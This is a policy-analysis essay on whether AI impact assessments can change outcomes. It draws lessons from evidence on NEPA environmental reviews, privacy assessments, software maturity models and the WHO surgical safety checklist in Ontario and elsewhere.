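Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compares AI assessments with five older kinds, including environmental and privacy assessments. In one example, the oil company Anadarko planned in 2014 to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who surveyed the air, soil, water and wildlife and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The federal Bureau of Land Management invited public comments before it decided on the permit.

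Anadarko had to justify the project, and the Bureau could question it, demand changes or refuse. Data & Society calls these two roles the "actor" and the "forum", and warns that many proposals for AI assessments give both roles to the same organisation. Canada's AIA mostly does this, since a department assesses its own system and needs outside approval only at Level IV.

The best evidence that environmental review changes decisions comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025). The study examined 108 US impact statements from a 22-year period and found that public comments had substantively altered the decision in 62% of cases.

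| What the agency changed | Statements with this change | Agency credited public comments |
|---|---|---|
| The alternatives under consideration | 78 | 69 |
| The mitigation plan | 45 | 45 |
| Its preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

(The paper's abstract also gives 11% as the share of cases where comments led to a new preferred alternative, although 21 of 104 is 20%.)

Few AI studies have counted changes to real decisions like these. But the explanations for the changes come from the agencies, and an agency that must respond to comments has a reason to credit the comments for changes it had already planned. Some of the 45 mitigation plans probably changed for other reasons, such as a new cost estimate.

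Ulibarri and colleagues found that public comments had much less influence in 27 water and energy projects in California. They used software to sort the sentences in each statement into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change. The balance of topics hardly changed between the draft and final versions. If agencies had taken the comments seriously, the final statements should have given more space to the topics the public cared about.

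The two results are compatible. An agency could move a dam to protect a fish run and still devote the same share of its pages to fish. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how much agencies wrote about each topic, not the detail of what they wrote. They also cite research in which comments from organised groups were more likely to get a substantive response than comments from individual residents. Benefit applicants would probably have the same disadvantage if a welfare office invited comments on its model.

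Older evaluations suggest that environmental assessment leads to small changes much more often than large ones. In a 1993 study included in a table by Cashmore, it led to minor changes in 47% of projects and major changes in 11%. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) reviewed such studies in *The interminable issue of effectiveness* and concluded that assessment had a limited role in decisions about design and approval. They attributed this mainly to its passive connection to those decisions. In the foreword to an international study from IAIA (1996), the professional association for impact assessment, the answer to whether assessment leads to better decisions is "a clear yes", but the association has an interest in that answer.

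The people who prepare an assessment may matter more than the document. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which the working group that prepared an impact statement influenced final decisions, while the statement itself had little effect. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) suggests that assessment requirements can also change whom an agency hires. An agency that builds dams may employ mostly civil engineers, but to study the effects on fish, it must hire fisheries scientists, who are likely to care about fish. This is an argument and not a measured effect, but it could apply to AI. A welfare office that had to study late rent payments might hire someone who understands how claimants live.

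### Courts and delay

NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental harm but doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. Opponents can still sue if they think an agency's review was inadequate. Ruple and Race's *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from 13 years and found that only one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation. Impact statements that agencies spent longer on were less likely to be challenged.

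Courts may influence agencies even when lawsuits are rare, because agencies could write more careful statements to avoid being sued. The link between time and lawsuits fits this explanation, though agencies might also use the extra time to settle disputes. Few AI assessments have faced a similar threat, but the case against South Wales Police is an exception.

The threat has also weakened in the United States. According to *NEPA Without CEQ*, the Supreme Court confirmed in May 2025 that NEPA is "purely procedural" and limited what judges may review. The White House also withdrew the regulations that, as the California Attorney General notes, had guided environmental reviews since 1978. Most of the evidence on NEPA therefore comes from a stricter system than the current one.

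Critics of NEPA mainly object to the time it takes. Mackenzie and Ruiz, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours reform, report that the average review takes 4.5 years and runs to thousands of pages. Hudson, in a law journal article, argues that full impact statements are uncommon and that reviews do not cause most delays. Both could be partly right. The 4.5-year average would be misleading if it covered only full statements, and a project may be waiting for money during the same years. GAO found that government-wide data on the number and type of most NEPA reviews are not readily available, so the dispute is hard to settle.

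A 4.5-year review would outlast many AI models. By comparison, most of the European start-ups that tried out a draft law estimated that an AI assessment would take five to 50 hours. But a 50-hour assessment leaves out much of what seems to make environmental review effective, such as a public draft, a comparison of alternatives and written answers to critics. Adding these steps would make an AI assessment take longer, so it would make sense to require them only for systems that could do serious harm.

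### Privacy assessments

Privacy assessments are closer to AI assessments because they also concern data systems, but the evidence on them is much weaker. No large study seems to have measured how many required assessments organisations complete, how good they are, or how often they lead organisations to change a system.

Data & Society's comparison identifies several weaknesses in the rules. US federal agencies must publish their privacy impact assessments, but the technical language often makes them hard for the public to understand. An agency can complete an assessment at any time before launch, so critics worry that it will come too late to influence the design. No single body has authority over the agency's actions, although the agency could face penalties under other laws. Both the US rules and European data protection law call for public consultation on assessments but don't give it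 a clear purpose, so an organisation may do little more than notify people.

A data protection regulator could fill much of the gap in the evidence by taking a random sample of 100 assessments, comparing each system's design before and after its assessment, and checking whether the organisation carried out the mitigations it listed. Counting completed assessments would not be enough, because a completed assessment can be deficient, as the one from South Wales Police was. Many regulators can already demand the records they would need.

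### Capability models in software

Studies of software capability models come closer to measuring results because software companies already count defects. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compared the maturity of the development process with product quality, development time and effort for 30 software products from one major IT firm.

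Harter and his co-authors found that products from more mature processes had higher quality. Mature practices required extra work, but the better quality saved more time and effort than the practices added. Suppose a product would normally take 10,000 hours. If planning and code reviews add 600 hours but prevent defects that would have taken 1,500 hours to fix, the product takes 9,100 hours.

A comparison between companies could easily produce a similar result even if maturity had no effect. A well-run company with experienced engineers would write good software anyway and would find it easier to get a high rating. Such companies also had a commercial reason to seek a high rating if they wanted defence contracts.

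Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter avoided most of this selection effect by studying a single firm. But a firm's maturity usually rises over time, and its later products may also benefit from better tools and more experienced staff. Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records from one division of an IT company to study quality at different stages of a product's life. Records this long can show whether better quality lasts, but other things are also more likely to change over such a long period.

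Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at the highest maturity level in four organisations. Most factors that researchers had linked to quality, effort and development time mattered less in these projects. The study included no projects at lower levels, so it can't show whether maturity made the projects more predictable or whether organisations with predictable projects are more likely to reach the top level.

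This research supports the idea that better processes can improve results, but fewer defects do not necessarily mean less harm. The welfare model could run without defects and still delay honest people's payments. A simple count also treats all defects alike, even though one that could shift a car into reverse matters more than hundreds of misspelled menus. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter mention such a fault, for which Jaguar recalled 68,000 cars. Organisations give themselves most responsible-AI maturity scores, and there is not even a basic count of defects to check the scores against.

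### Two studies of surgical checklists

Surgery has the best data of the four fields. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks that the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour, and counts the sponges.

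*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Thousands of hospitals then adopted it. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patient outcomes before and after the province's hospitals introduced one.

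| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |
| Evidence of use | Staff took all six of the safety measures studied for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals reported at least 98% compliance after June 2010 |

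The changes in deaths and complications in Ontario were not statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. The results are compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher odds. They rule out a fall in deaths as large as in the eight hospitals, where the death rate dropped by almost half.

### Why the results differed

One explanation, put forward in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, is that many Ontario hospitals completed the checklist without using it properly. Two of the paper's four authors had led Toronto's part of the eight-hospital study. The paper notes that nobody audited the compliance figures and that some surgeons were dismissive of the checklist. It also argues that Urbach and colleagues measured the results too soon, because their second measurement period began three months after each hospital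 introduced the checklist.

The article is less convincing on statistics. A p-value of 0.07 means that if the checklist had no effect, a difference in deaths at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The article instead treats it as 93% confidence that the checklist would have prevented about 70 deaths. It also suggests that low-risk operations hid a benefit for higher-risk patients. Day surgery made up about 61% of the operations, but among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

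Evidence from Scotland better supports the importance of implementation. According to Longwoods, Scotland's health service appointed local champions at every hospital and monitored how they introduced the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014, in which the checklist's introduction coincided with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. The death rate had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year beforehand, and fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in care is an unlikely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, other parts of which may also have helped surgical patients.

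Critics think the early studies exaggerated the checklist's benefit. In a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, Urbach and Dimick argue that simple before-and-after comparisons are unreliable, partly because surgical deaths were already falling. Haynes and colleagues had anticipated this objection and limited their study to less than a year, too short for such a trend to halve the death rate. They could not rule out that staff worked more carefully because they knew about the study, although results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room.

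Urbach and Dimick make a stronger case about selection effects. In one Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell sharply only for patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist. But a team treating someone with severe bleeding may not have time to finish the checklist, and that patient is also more likely to die. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme had 22% fewer deaths, but the state as a whole showed no improvement. Haynes and Gawande see this as evidence that proper support works. Urbach and Dimick reply that these hospitals differed from the rest in many ways. The only randomised trial published at the time, in just two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths, and the researchers excluded patients whose teams had not followed the checklist.

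The hospitals also had different starting points. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in lower-income countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in high-income ones, a drop that could have been chance. Before the checklist, staff in the eight hospitals failed to give antibiotics properly to 44% of the patients who needed them. If the checklist worked mainly by preventing this mistake, those hospitals would benefit about four times as much as hospitals that made it only 10% of the time. Ontario hospitals may already have been following most of the steps.

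In the 2009 study, complications may have fallen for different reasons at different hospitals. At one, they fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, while the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%. Fewer infections account for most of the drop. At another, in a high-income country, staff took all six safety measures for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist may have improved communication, which the six measures mostly don't cover, or something else may have caused the fall.

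All three explanations are probably partly right. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that the checklist had inconsistent effects. Cristancho, Lingard and Mitchell report that the mixed results led to calls to reconsider making it compulsory. Urbach and Dimick still want hospitals to use the checklist because it improves teamwork.

Ontario is the most relevant case for governments that require AI assessments. The province required hospitals to report whether they had completed a surgical checklist, and almost all reported that they had. Without the records of deaths and complications, the policy would have looked like a complete success. Practitioners who helped design AI fairness checklists similarly worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking.

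### Conditions that seem to matter

Differences between and within these fields suggest four conditions that help an instrument change results, though no study has tested them one at a time.

| Condition | An example with it | An example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | The public comments on US impact statements, and opponents can sue | Nobody audited the compliance figures in Ontario |
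| Power to refuse | The Bureau of Land Management could deny Anadarko a permit | No single body can stop a US agency because of its privacy assessment |
| Measured results | Hospitals record deaths, and software companies record defects | Environmental studies count changed decisions but rarely measure the environment |
| Real use | Scottish hospitals had local champions and monitoring | English hospitals documented the checklist well but used it unevenly |

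Each condition leaves a gap that another can fill. Outside scrutiny can reveal a problem, but someone still needs the power to act on it. Measured results can show that an instrument isn't working, but not whether the instrument is useless or staff are ignoring it. Observers in a random sample of Ontario operating rooms could have answered that question. For AI, an inspector could also attend a sample of assessment meetings and check whether the team made the changes it agreed to.

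### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI system can change every month, unlike a gas well, which stays where a company drills it. Data & Society warns that the impacts in an early assessment may differ from those that appear once a system is in use. If the welfare office retrained its model every three months and assessed it once a year, it would never assess most versions. The surgical checklist avoids this problem because the team repeats it for every operation. The closest equivalent for AI would be a short check before each update.

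Harm from AI is also harder to count. Hospitals record a death whether or not anyone suspects a mistake, so Urbach and colleagues could study more than 200,000 operations using existing records. The welfare office has no similar record of applicants who missed their rent. A hospital also uses the checklist on thousands of patients a year, whereas an office may assess only one or two AI systems, so researchers would need to combine results from many organisations to detect even a large effect.

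AI systems can also do harm when they work as intended. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition, which can misidentify someone but can also discourage people from joining a protest even when it identifies everyone correctly. An error count, like the defect counts in software, would miss the second kind of harm.

An AI system is easier to change than a finished dam. In an afternoon, the welfare office could raise the score that triggers an investigation. It could also test a new version in the background without affecting any payments. The mostly minor changes that follow environmental reviews may therefore understate what AI assessments could achieve. But the office could lower the score again just as quickly after the assessment, so someone would need to check that the change was still in place.
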